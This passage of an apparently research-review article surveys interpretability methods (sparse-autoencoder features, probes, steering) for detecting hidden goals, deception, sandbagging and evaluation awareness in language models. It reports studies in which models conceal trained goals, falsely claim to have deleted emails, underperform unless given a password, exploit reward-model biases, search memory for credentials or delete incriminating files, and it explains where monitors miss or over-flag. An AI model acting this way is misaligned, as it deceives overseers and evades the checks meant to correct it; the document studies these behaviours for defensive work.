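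They also came closer than the other studies to testing for a hidden aim. They used eight models that researchers had trained to pursue a secret goal and deny having it, and compared the models' false denials with true denials of goals they did not have. On five of the eight, the probes' AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997. A method that reads only the text can't achieve this, because one model's lie can be word for word the same as another's honest answer. However, a much simpler method did about as well. It measured how much more probable "No" was than "Yes" as the model's answer when the model was asked whether it had answered truthfully. Its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probes.

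One of the eight models steered enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company but behaved normally with free users. When the model denied having this goal, the probe flagged 94% of the denials made to enterprise customers but only 2% of those made to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to a free user. If so, the probe is working correctly, but a team that tested the model only as a free user would learn nothing about how it treats enterprise customers.

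All four probe designs in this study read activations directly, so the results don't show whether SAE features would also improve with more data.

### What features did well

SAE features were useful for finding flaws in datasets. When Smith and colleagues looked for features that separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, one of the best responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team removed this and other formatting differences before running the main tests. The SAE therefore contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect result by helping to clean its training data.

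Kantamneni and colleagues similarly used features to find flaws in two datasets. In a dataset of human and AI writing, they found through a punctuation feature that the AI texts usually ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a feature for bad grammar often conflicted with the labels. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences and judged 25% of the labels to be wrong. The researchers could have found both flaws with an ordinary linear probe by looking at the text it scored highest, but features were more convenient because each one comes with its own examples and often a label describing it.

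Features may also be easier to combine over a long text than raw activations. A harmful passage can occur anywhere in a conversation, so a monitor might record each feature's highest value. Doing the same with the individual dimensions of an activation works poorly, because a single dimension usually has no meaning of its own. In a 2024 study of prompts about misusing biology, Bricken and colleagues found that SAE classifiers built this way did slightly better than activation probes.

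Kantamneni and colleagues examined this advantage on 60 of their datasets. SAE classifiers that used only the last token outperformed the competing probes on 2.2% of tasks. SAE classifiers that used each feature's highest value across tokens did so on 19.6%, but the competing probes still used only the last token. When those probes could learn which tokens to attend to, the figure fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent advantage came from comparing the SAE classifiers with weaker probes.

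The clearest practical success for SAE classifiers is a personal-data detector that the interpretability company Goodfire built for Rakuten, a Japanese technology group. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (Goodfire, 2025) describes the detector, which runs Llama 3.1 8B alongside the main model and marks names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in users' messages. For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained it only on artificial messages, but it had to work on real ones in English and Japanese. The SAE version found more of the personal data in real messages than any of the probes on the original activations, and Rakuten put it into use.

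Goodfire suggests several reasons its result differs from the others. The change from artificial to real messages may have been larger than the changes in earlier tests. Its SAE had eight features per activation dimension, compared with about 32 in most earlier work, so general features may have been less likely to split into specific ones. The detector also classified single tokens instead of whole prompts, and much of the text was Japanese. On English text alone, the SAE version did not beat the probe.

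This is a company's report on its own product, and a smaller language model trained specifically for the task matched or beat the SAE detector on real messages. The task also suits SAEs unusually well, because a phone number is recognisable and appears at a particular place in the text. Sparse codes tend to preserve stable cues of this kind, which a model's aim may lack.

### False alarms in a million transcripts

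Suppose that a company checks 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain the misconduct it is looking for. Its detector catches 80% of the bad transcripts and flags only 1% of the others:

| | Bad transcripts | Ordinary transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 989,901 |

Only 80 of the 10,079 flagged transcripts are bad, so the precision is about 0.8%. Reviewers would have to read about 126 transcripts for each real case. In general, if a fraction b of the transcripts are bad, and the detector flags a fraction t of the bad ones and a fraction f of the rest,

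precision = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

For half of the alarms to be real, f would have to be about 0.008%, or one false alarm per 12,500 ordinary transcripts. A rate that low is difficult to measure, because a test on 125,000 ordinary transcripts would produce only about ten false alarms. The whole out-of-distribution set in the DeepMind study had 3,850 prompts.

Watching many features makes this worse. Suppose that a team watches 50 features with labels such as "deception", "secrecy" and "manipulation", each active on 1% of ordinary transcripts. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is active on an ordinary transcript is

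1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

The team would flag about 395,000 ordinary transcripts. Real features for related ideas tend to be active together, which would lower the total, but the extra features would also add less information. If the features were independent, each could be active on only about 0.02% of ordinary transcripts to keep the combined rate at 1%.

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most deceptive runs when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested probes on AI agents that sometimes gave users false reports of what they had done, such as claiming to have deleted emails when they had deleted none. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but with the threshold set to flag 1% of innocent turns, it caught only 19% of the runs that contained a false claim. Allowing 2% raised this to 57%, and allowing 5% raised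 it to 100%. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If errors on different turns were independent, a 1% false-positive rate per turn would cause a false alarm in about 15% of honest runs of that length.

The researchers fed the Gemini agents' transcripts to a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probe to that model's activations. This is a useful way to check an agent's honesty, but because it relies on how another model represents the transcript, it provides no evidence about what the agent itself was representing when it wrote the report.

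Harmful requests can also be harder to detect in long prompts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, because the harmless tokens lower the average. If 100 tokens in a million-token prompt score 10 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.001.

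Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt avoids the dilution, but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. One probe that used the highest score missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. A better design used the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, weighted by importance. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts. The same trade-off applies to a monitor that records each SAE feature's highest value.

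When Kramár and colleagues set thresholds, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They also combined two detectors, using a probe for the clear cases and a language model that read the text for the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts. The combination made fewer errors than either detector alone, though the margins of error were wide. The work led to probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

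In the earlier example, suppose a second detector reads every flagged transcript, keeps 95% of the real cases and rejects 99% of the false alarms. This leaves 76 real cases and about 100 false alarms, so precision rises from 0.8% to 43%. A team that only wants examples to study, as when Anthropic monitors training transcripts, can also read the highest-scoring transcripts first and stop when it has enough.

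Both approaches require someone to tell real cases from false alarms by reading them. A reader can usually do this when a user has asked for help with an attack. It is much harder in a case like the contract summary, which reads the same no matter why the clause is missing.

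## Testing whether a feature affects behaviour

A feature can predict a behaviour well without influencing it. Suppose a "concealment" feature is active whenever a model leaves the termination clause out of a contract summary. Later layers may use the feature to select what to include. Alternatively, harsh wording in the clause could activate the feature and separately lead the model to avoid the subject, or the feature could respond to an omission the model has already made. A monitor would raise the same alarm in all three cases, but the feature helps explain the omission only in the first.

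*Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a real example, using linear directions instead of SAE features. One direction detected tests with an AUROC of about 0.99, but this fell to 0.635 on prompts that framed the test in new ways. The experimenter therefore steered at an earlier layer, where the direction had generalised better. Steering there did not make the model sandbag at the strengths tried.

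### Four ways to test a feature

Let x be the activation, d the feature's direction (of length 1) and f its strength. Researchers can test the feature's influence in four ways:

- *Amplification* replaces x with x + αd, where the researchers choose α.
- *Suppression* replaces x with x − αd.
- *Removal*, or ablation, replaces x with x − fd.
- *Gradient attribution* estimates the effect of removal without carrying it out.

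The estimate needs a number m that measures the behaviour, such as how strongly the model prefers "Yes" to "No" as the next token. The gradient ∇m gives the rate at which m changes when the activation moves slightly in each direction. Removing the feature should then lower m by about

f × (∇m · d)

If f is 5 and ∇m · d is 0.2, the estimate is 1. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to the gradient gets an estimate of 0, however active it is. One calculation gives the estimates for every feature, whereas removing features to measure their effects takes a separate run for each one.

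The estimate can be badly wrong when one feature can substitute for another. Suppose m = min(1, f₁ + f₂), and both features have strength 1. The gradient is zero, and removing either feature leaves m at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports a similar result in a small Qwen model. Suppressing any one of three features related to philosophy and wonder left the model's recipes intact. When all three were suppressed, the recipes kept their sentence structure but had placeholders instead of content.

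Suppression and removal can also give different results. In the earlier example of the secret share trade, removing the inactive secrecy feature changed nothing, but subtracting 3 units along its direction would take the secrecy out. Successful suppression therefore doesn't show that the feature was active.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification produces the behaviour | The direction can cause the behaviour | Whether the feature does so at its ordinary strength |
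| Suppression reduces the behaviour | The behaviour depends on something along this direction | Whether the feature was active, and whether the model lost some other ability |
| Removal reduces the behaviour | The feature contributed on this prompt | Whether it represented an aim or only information the model needed |
| Removal changes nothing | The model didn't need this feature alone | Whether other features took over |
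| The gradient estimate is large | A small change in the feature would matter | What a large change would do |

The text that activates a feature is a poor guide to how the feature affects the model's output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured how well features in two Gemma 2 models detected particular words and how well they made the model write those words. Few features did both well. Those that detected words were mostly in early layers, and those that promoted words were mostly in late layers. A feature that detects concealment well may therefore have little effect when researchers amplify it, though it could still pass information to later features that affect the output.

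### Damage, overlap and controls

Strong steering can damage a model in ways that resemble a change in its behaviour. When Arad and colleagues greatly amplified a feature for the word "primary", the model mostly repeated "school". A reader can see that this text is broken, but a safety classifier can count garbled text as harmful, as Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*. They also found that how precise a feature seems depends on the method it is compared with.

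Researchers usually limit the share of incoherent answers, but their checks can miss damage. In some of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's tests, checks for loops and length flagged nothing even though the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. Answers can also remain coherent while the model loses ability. According to *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), amplifying refusal features made a model more resistant to jailbreaks but lowered its scores on unrelated tasks. Sometimes no steering strength works well. In *Selectively reducing eval awareness and murder in Gemma 3*, steering with a murder-related feature could not bring the behaviour close to zero without many responses becoming incoherent.

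Steering with random directions helps to distinguish the effect of a feature from the effect of disturbing the model, provided that the random directions disturb it as much as the feature does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose random directions that changed the activation's length and angle about as much as suppressing their three features did. A strict check found placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers with the features suppressed and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions. The damage evidently depended on which directions they changed.

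A steering test needs more than one random feature as a control, because random features can also have large effects. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that steering with a random feature reduced refusals to nearly zero on both safe and unsafe prompts. If that feature had been labelled "permission", the result would have looked like excellent evidence for the label.

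Comparing a feature with random directions also can't rule out that its effect comes from overlap with a direction already known to cause the behaviour. Adding αd changes the activation's component along another direction by α cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering Qwen 14B towards "self-awareness" raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4% to 42%. The loss of safety correlated with overlap between the steering directions and the model's refusal direction. A random direction would seldom overlap as much, so a feature could have a larger effect than random directions because of this overlap, not because of the concept it is thought to represent.

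A weak steering effect can also mislead. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* reports that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes corrects itself mid-answer, returning to the user's question while the steering continues.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), from OpenAI, provides the strongest evidence that a labelled feature can control misbehaviour. It studies models that behave badly in general after training on one narrow kind of bad example. For instance, after training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

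The team used a dictionary of 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's middle layer and narrowed it down in four steps:

1. They ran the model before and after the bad training on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misbehaviour, and selected 1,000 features whose average activation had risen.
2. They amplified each of these in the original model at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misbehaviour.
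3. They tried 15 strengths for each of the 40 and used the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.
4. They kept the ten most effective features, suppressed them in the misaligned models, and examined the text that activated them.

The most effective feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it "toxic persona". Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and suppressing it reduced misbehaviour in the misaligned models. The change in its activation also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. When models were trained on mixtures of good and bad data, the feature became more active with only 5% bad data, a level at which the researchers' tests showed no misbehaviour.

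General damage to the model would not easily explain these results, because different features caused different kinds of misconduct. The toxic-persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce factual errors.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their search was easier than monitoring for an unknown aim. They already knew what the misbehaviour looked like, a model could grade it, and they could compare the model they were studying before and after brief training. When they ranked features using only the training examples, the toxic-persona feature came 58th, so an auditor would have had to recognise it among dozens of others. A persona is also broader than an aim, so the feature can explain why a model writes like a villain without identifying what it is trying to achieve in a particular answer.

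In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, amplifying a feature for harmful jailbreak personas made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after the bad training. In the other three models, they took features that had changed substantially during training and compared those chosen for their labels with those chosen at random. The highest rate of coherent but misaligned answers averaged 2.2% to 4.6% for the features chosen by label and at most 0.2% for the random ones.

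The labels therefore helped, unlike in *The Secret Agenda*, where suppressing deception features one at a time never produced an honest answer. But only a fifth of the features that Vetter and colleagues chose could induce misalignment, and how much a feature's activation had changed did not predict its effect. The features that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 also did not reliably suppress it.

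### Secret-keeping in Qwen3-4B

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, tested features more closely related to concealment. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 100 prompts that contained a secret word, an instruction to keep it hidden and a user's request for it. They used attribution graphs to trace the influence of words such as "hidden" and "confidential" through to the output. They looked for features related to secrecy, concealment or negation, and kept 112 that could reverse the model's choice to reveal or withhold the word.

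They then steered the ten that appeared in the most prompts:

- Suppression made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it.
- Amplification made the model withhold the word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it.
- Amplification also made the model reveal the word in 50% of the cases where it had withheld it.

Two features, "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information", had most of the influence. Suppressing just these two ended all the concealment, while suppressing two of the other eight ended 46% of it on average.

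The suppression result can't be due to garbled text alone, because the model had to write the secret word. But the model was following an instruction to conceal, and the researchers had traced the features from the words of that instruction. Suppressing those features may have kept later layers from using the instruction at all, and a model without the instruction would naturally answer the question. The intervention also did more than remove the features. Lim and colleagues' formula subtracts five times a feature's original strength, leaving it at −4 times that strength, a value it could never reach in normal use.

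The amplification result is weaker. They counted every answer that didn't reveal the word as deceptive, so the 21% could include nonsense as well as concealment. They tried only one steering strength, and their control features all came from the same list of 112. These controls show that the most frequent features mattered more than others on the list, but they don't show what equally strong steering with unrelated features would do.

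### One feature that can encourage or prevent misconduct

It seems odd that amplifying secrecy features would make a model reveal a secret, but Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a similar reversal. The researchers took a transcript in which an early version of the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it lacked. They then generated new continuations while steering a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code".

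Both strong amplification and suppression of the feature reduced the search. When the feature was suppressed, the idea of searching did not arise, and the model carried on with the task by ordinary means. Under amplification, the model often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue, well before its text became incoherent. In some other settings, moderate amplification made misconduct more common, and stronger amplification made it less common again.

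Anthropic explains this as a "dual role". The feature represents the risky action but also has a negative connotation. At low strength, it makes the action more salient, so the model is more likely to take it. At high strength, the negative connotation triggers refusal. Invented numbers show how the two effects combine:

| Feature strength | Chance that the idea arises | Chance of refusal if it arises | Chance of the action |
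|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | 0% |
| 1 | 40% | 5% | 38% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 64% |
| 3 | 95% | 70% | 29% |
| 4 | 100% | 98% | 2% |

If the feature's usual strength is 2, setting it to either 0 or 4 nearly eliminates the action. If its usual strength is 1, raising it to 2 makes the action more common.

In support of this explanation, Anthropic compared the feature with directions for emotions. The ten most similar were all negative, but even the top three, "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the feature. Another explanation is possible because the researchers steered at every token, including those in the user's request. Amplifying the feature may have made the request itself seem dangerous, which would lead to refusal even if the feature had no such effect when the model considered its own next step.

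On either explanation, the same feature can be active when the model is leaning towards an action or holding back from it. A label such as "unsafe and risky code" beside a model's plan therefore doesn't show whether the feature is making the action more or less likely. Researchers would learn more from slightly raising and lowering the feature around its ordinary strength, on the same transcript, than from strong steering. They also need to record what the model does when it doesn't search for credentials, because a count of searches alone wouldn't distinguish refusals from ordinary solutions.

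### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Some features represent a model's situation rather than an action, and these can also affect its behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 artificial scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence. The model never misbehaved, but in over 80% of its answers it mentioned that it might be in a test. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test.

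The researchers suppressed ten SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". They also suppressed four directions made by subtracting activations on one prompt from those on a contrasting prompt. Every intervention made the model mention tests less often. Some led to misconduct, in at most 8–9% of scenarios and usually in 5% or fewer. Ten random SAE features at the same strength produced no misconduct, so the disturbance alone probably wasn't the cause.

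The effect depended heavily on the scenario. Misconduct rose from zero to one or a few cases in 50 in a test for research sabotage, but stayed at zero in a test for financial crimes. Even with the most effective suppression, the model's misconduct rate stayed below the 11% that the older Claude Sonnet 4 reached in the original scenarios without steering.

Anthropic considered several other explanations. The steering might have weakened the model's reasoning or made it take every available action without considering the ethics. In one answer, the model finished its routine tasks and then deleted incriminating files without discussing the deletion. The chosen directions might also combine evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour. Anthropic thought this less likely because neither the labels nor the contrasting prompts referred to ethics, but the "self-awareness" result in Qwen 14B shows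 that a direction can weaken refusal even without such references.

In one longer test with the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, the model used real user data marked "Do Not Use" and stated that this violated the policy, so missing the rule can't explain its behaviour.

Anthropic ran a related experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, using only evaluation-awareness directions derived from contrasting prompts. Suppressing these directions mainly increased cooperation with users' misuse and had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. This pattern would be expected if the steering had partly weakened refusal. Even if recognising a test makes a model behave better, an active evaluation-awareness feature doesn't show that the model intends to misbehave when nobody is testing it.

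### Steering a model that underperforms on purpose

If steering a sandbagging feature restored a model's hidden abilities, that would be good evidence that the feature was involved in hiding them. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?*, a forum post, describes a small test of this. The experimenters instructed Llama 3.3 70B to do badly on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then steered it with 15 features: five related to sandbagging, five to expertise and five to neither. They measured success as

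recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6%) / (58.6% − 15.6%)

The best result was a recovery of about 25%, which corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 26%. Random guessing on these four-option questions would score 25%, which already counts as a recovery of 22%. Steering may only have stopped the model from avoiding the right answers, without restoring its use of what it knew.

The features related to sandbagging did only slightly better than the unrelated ones, and even a feature for Japanese emoticons had some success. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, reports that steering with evaluation-related features only partly uncovered sandbagging.

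Adding random noise to a model can have a similar effect to steering a feature. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports that noise improved the accuracy of models that were underperforming and lowered that of ordinary models. If steering a feature improves a model's accuracy, the model may therefore have been holding back, but the improvement is weak evidence that the feature's label explains why.

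Training has been more effective than steering. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute, in which one team trained five models and another tried to identify which were sandbagging. The sandbagging models performed fully only when a prompt contained a password. Using transcripts, prompts and linear probes, the investigators classified only one of the five models correctly. They tried SAEs only afterwards, when they knew the answers. Training on a single correct example from a test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It also improved some of the honest models, so the investigators still classified only two of the five correctly.

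## Cases where features revealed a plan or a hidden goal

Features have sometimes shown what a model was about to write before it wrote it. The best-known example is a rhyming couplet in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. The researchers trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose 30 million features can contribute to every later layer, and used it to draw attribution graphs.

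### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude answered "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected to find improvisation, in which the model writes a sensible line and looks for a rhyme only at the last word. They found something else:

1. They drew an attribution graph backwards from "rabbit". Some of the most important features were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line.
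2. The graph showed how these features became active. Features on the word "it" promoted features for the rhyming sound, which promoted features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then promoted other features, at the end of the second line, that make the model write the word.
3. The researchers suppressed both candidates and amplified a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. They tried this at one token after another, and it affected the last word only at the line break.
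4. They drew a second graph for the word "like", in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features appeared there too, promoting features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead.

Researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems and let Claude write the whole line. The line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases, and the rest of it usually changed to fit. After a first line about moonlight, Claude normally wrote about the peaceful night. With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected, it wrote about the moon lighting the path of a lone white rabbit. One injection of "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare", so the "rabbit" feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word.

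Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or Claude may not have planned. They got a satisfying explanation from their graphs for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes.

### Why this counts as a plan

A model isn't necessarily planning just because its later words can be predicted from its activations. As Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a detector could easily predict the later output of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6. They require a representation of the future word both to cause the model to write that word later and to shape the words in between so that it fits. In "The capital of Texas is", for example, a representation of "Austin" may be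 active as early as "Texas" and cause the model to write "Austin". This is backward planning only if the same representation also helps to produce "is", which is unlikely because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

The "rabbit" features have both effects. Replacing the aim they represented also changed what the model did, so Claude intended to end its line with "rabbit" in the minimal sense of intent used here.

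A planned word is very different from a concealed aim. The user had asked for a rhyme, and the planned word appeared seven words into the line. The researchers could tell which word to trace back from because they knew the line would end in a rhyme. But a model that leaves a clause out of a contract summary to get a signature may never write a word that reveals that aim. For such cases, Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing back from a direction that represents a whole action, such as making a particular suggestion, but they note that few researchers have tried this.

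A feature for a planned word also looks the same whether or not the model is planning. The "green" feature is active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning features in Qwen3 models likewise just represent the word. Someone who saw the "rabbit" feature active after a line about a carrot could reasonably have attributed it to the topic, and only interventions showed that it was part of a plan.

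### Rhymes in other models

Claude's weights are private, so outside researchers have looked for the same behaviour in open models, with mixed results. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the same first line, and it replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They looked for SAE features that pointed to a later word. Suppressing such a feature also had to change the next word, the later word and at least one word in between. No feature met both conditions. Features for "habit" mattered only immediately before the model wrote it, so the model was apparently improvising.

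The same model did plan in some programming tasks. When it wrote code to sort pairs by their second element, a feature for the "1" that identifies that element was active eight tokens before the model wrote it. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket early and leave out the instruction to sort by the second element.

Hanna and Ameisen found short-range planning in Qwen3 14B. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" were active and helped the model choose "an" over "a". Ablating these features made "an" less likely. The model planned less in couplets. When they steered the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the models did little to prepare for the new rhyme, since the words leading up to it suited it no better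 than the original words did.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) are more positive in *What's the plan?*, which covers 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered a single token using the average difference between lines with two different rhymes. They then deleted the first line and the final word, and had the model fill in the ending. Every model chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the middle of the line must have been leading towards it. When they steered a model to a different rhyme, the middle of the line usually led towards that one instead.

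These studies got different results partly because they intervened at different places. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes that could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models they tested. They then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this switched up to 63% of lines to the other rhyme (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, it had almost no effect. Those two models seem to get the rhyme from the last word of the first line when they generate the rhyming word.

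Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but few of them at the line break. Steering at the last word may simply change which sound the model has to match, as editing the first line would, and a model can respond to that without having planned a rhyme. The Llama result also shows a limit of monitoring, because someone who read the rhyme from Llama's activations at the line break would have predicted the ending correctly, even though Llama wasn't using that information.

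A reported replication in two smaller models showed less than it first seemed to. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), Jacopin suppressed features for one rhyme in Gemma 2 2B and injected a feature for "around". The probability of "around" rose from about 5 in 100 million to 46%, but only when the feature was injected at one token. According to a July 2026 correction, this was the last token in the prompt, directly before the word the model had to predict. The same intervention at the line break had no effect. The experiment therefore shows that a feature can determine the next word, which is a much weaker result than showing that the model plans a line.

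### An answer worked out backwards

Lindsey and colleagues also describe a case that is closer to concealment. They gave Claude a maths question along with an answer suggested by the user. Claude wrote out what looked like an ordinary calculation, but the attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer to an intermediate value that would lead to it. When the researchers changed the suggestion, Claude's working changed to reach the new answer. On an easier question that involved the square root of 64, Claude calculated 8 and reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

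The features here revealed something that the written reasoning misrepresented. But the researchers already had a clear guess about what they would find, and changing the suggested answer would have revealed the problem without any features. The graph also couldn't show why Claude used the suggestion, because this method doesn't trace what makes a model attend to one part of a prompt rather than another.

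### A model trained to exploit its graders

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a Claude Haiku model a secret goal and had four teams investigate the model to test whether they could find it. The goal was to get higher scores by exploiting biases in *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. The Haiku model also learned to keep quiet about this. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* and released the resulting model.

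The training had three parts:

1. The model read invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, which the documents attributed to an Oxford study. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, however unsuitable.
2. It learned to exploit most of these biases in its answers. The Anthropic team used example answers and reinforcement learning, while the Llama version learned from pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. Both teams held some biases back.
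3. It learned to hide the goal. For the Llama version, Claude wrote questions designed to draw out a confession, and training favoured evasive answers over candid ones.

Both models became more likely to exploit the biases the researchers had held back. This is the main reason to think they had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

The SAE used in the original audit had been trained on the invented documents, which matters when judging how much it contributed. An auditor who looks up the passages that most strongly activate a feature about reward-model biases will be reading the documents used to train the goal into the model. Searching the training data for "reward model" should find the same documents with less effort. The feature can add evidence that the concept is active while the model is answering an unrelated question. It could also help an auditor who has the training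 data but doesn't know what to search for.

The original model's output could also reveal information about its biases. One method is to ask the model to complete a passage about an assistant with strange habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and to explain their cause. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Marks and colleagues found that 11.4% of samples from this method revealed such information, compared with 1.2% when the model wrote the user's side of a conversation. If samples are independent, 100 from the first method would almost certainly include at least one revealing sample, and 100 from the second would have about a 70% chance of including one.

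Both methods failed on the Llama version after it was trained in concealment, so it is a better test of whether features can reveal what the output does not. Sheshadri and colleagues used a public Goodfire SAE for the ordinary Llama model, which had not been trained on the invented documents. They summed each feature's activation on the token that introduces the assistant's reply, across all the prompts in a training set, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One of these, feature 30277, was active wherever the model exploited a bias, including on needless decimal places, film recommendations and appeals to vote, which have little in common except the hidden goal. It was also active on the invented documents.

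This is an impressive find, but the researchers could recognise the pattern because they knew the list of biases and had the documents. In the original Llama model, the same feature activates mostly on technical text, including chemistry and machine learning, so a label based on that text would give no hint of a hidden goal. Sheshadri and colleagues say they are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped an auditing team.

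### Features for the goal in every conversation

Lindsey and colleagues studied the original Haiku model using a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features. They trained it on general text and the invented documents, but not on conversations. One feature was active in ordinary text almost exclusively on passages about the fictional study or its biases. The researchers then gave the model 100 short questions and statements laid out as conversations with an assistant, and the feature was active on all 100. Without that layout, it was active on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. (One of the biases concerns poems.)

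They found five more features that seemed related to the biases. Suppressing the features related to the biases changed what the model wrote:

| Behaviour | Normally | With the features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem it has just written | About 48% | About 12% |
| Ending a list of law schools with advice to call 911 about crimes | 42% | 6% |
| Ending the same list with an appeal to vote | 56% | 0% |
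| Naming the best ingredient for soup | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

The extra verse and the advice about 911 were among the biases the researchers had held back from training. The features therefore affected several unrelated behaviours, including some that training had never directly rewarded, as we would expect of a general aim.

A graph can add detail to a suppression test. In the chocolate example, it showed that the features for the biases contributed only weakly to "chocolate". Features for other cooking topics, such as herbs, promoted it more strongly by routes that didn't involve the biases. Training had evidently given the model both a habit of mentioning chocolate and a reason to do so, which an observer couldn't have told apart from the output alone.

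The main feature would be almost useless as a monitor, though, because it was active in all 100 conversations and so can't show which answers the goal has affected. It reflects a trait of the model's character as an assistant rather than what the model is doing at a particular moment. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that auditors could look for other features tied to the conversation format to find a model's most ingrained traits.

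It is also unclear whether these features represent the goal itself or only the model's knowledge of the biases. A model that aimed for high scores but could no longer recall what reward models score highly would also stop adding verses about its poems. Lindsey and colleagues think the link between the biases and the assistant format most likely formed when the model learned to pursue its goal. Some of it might have come from the documents, which are about how AI assistants are trained. Running the same 100 conversations through a model trained on the documents but not trained to pursue the goal would help settle this.

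### Comparing concealing and confessing answers

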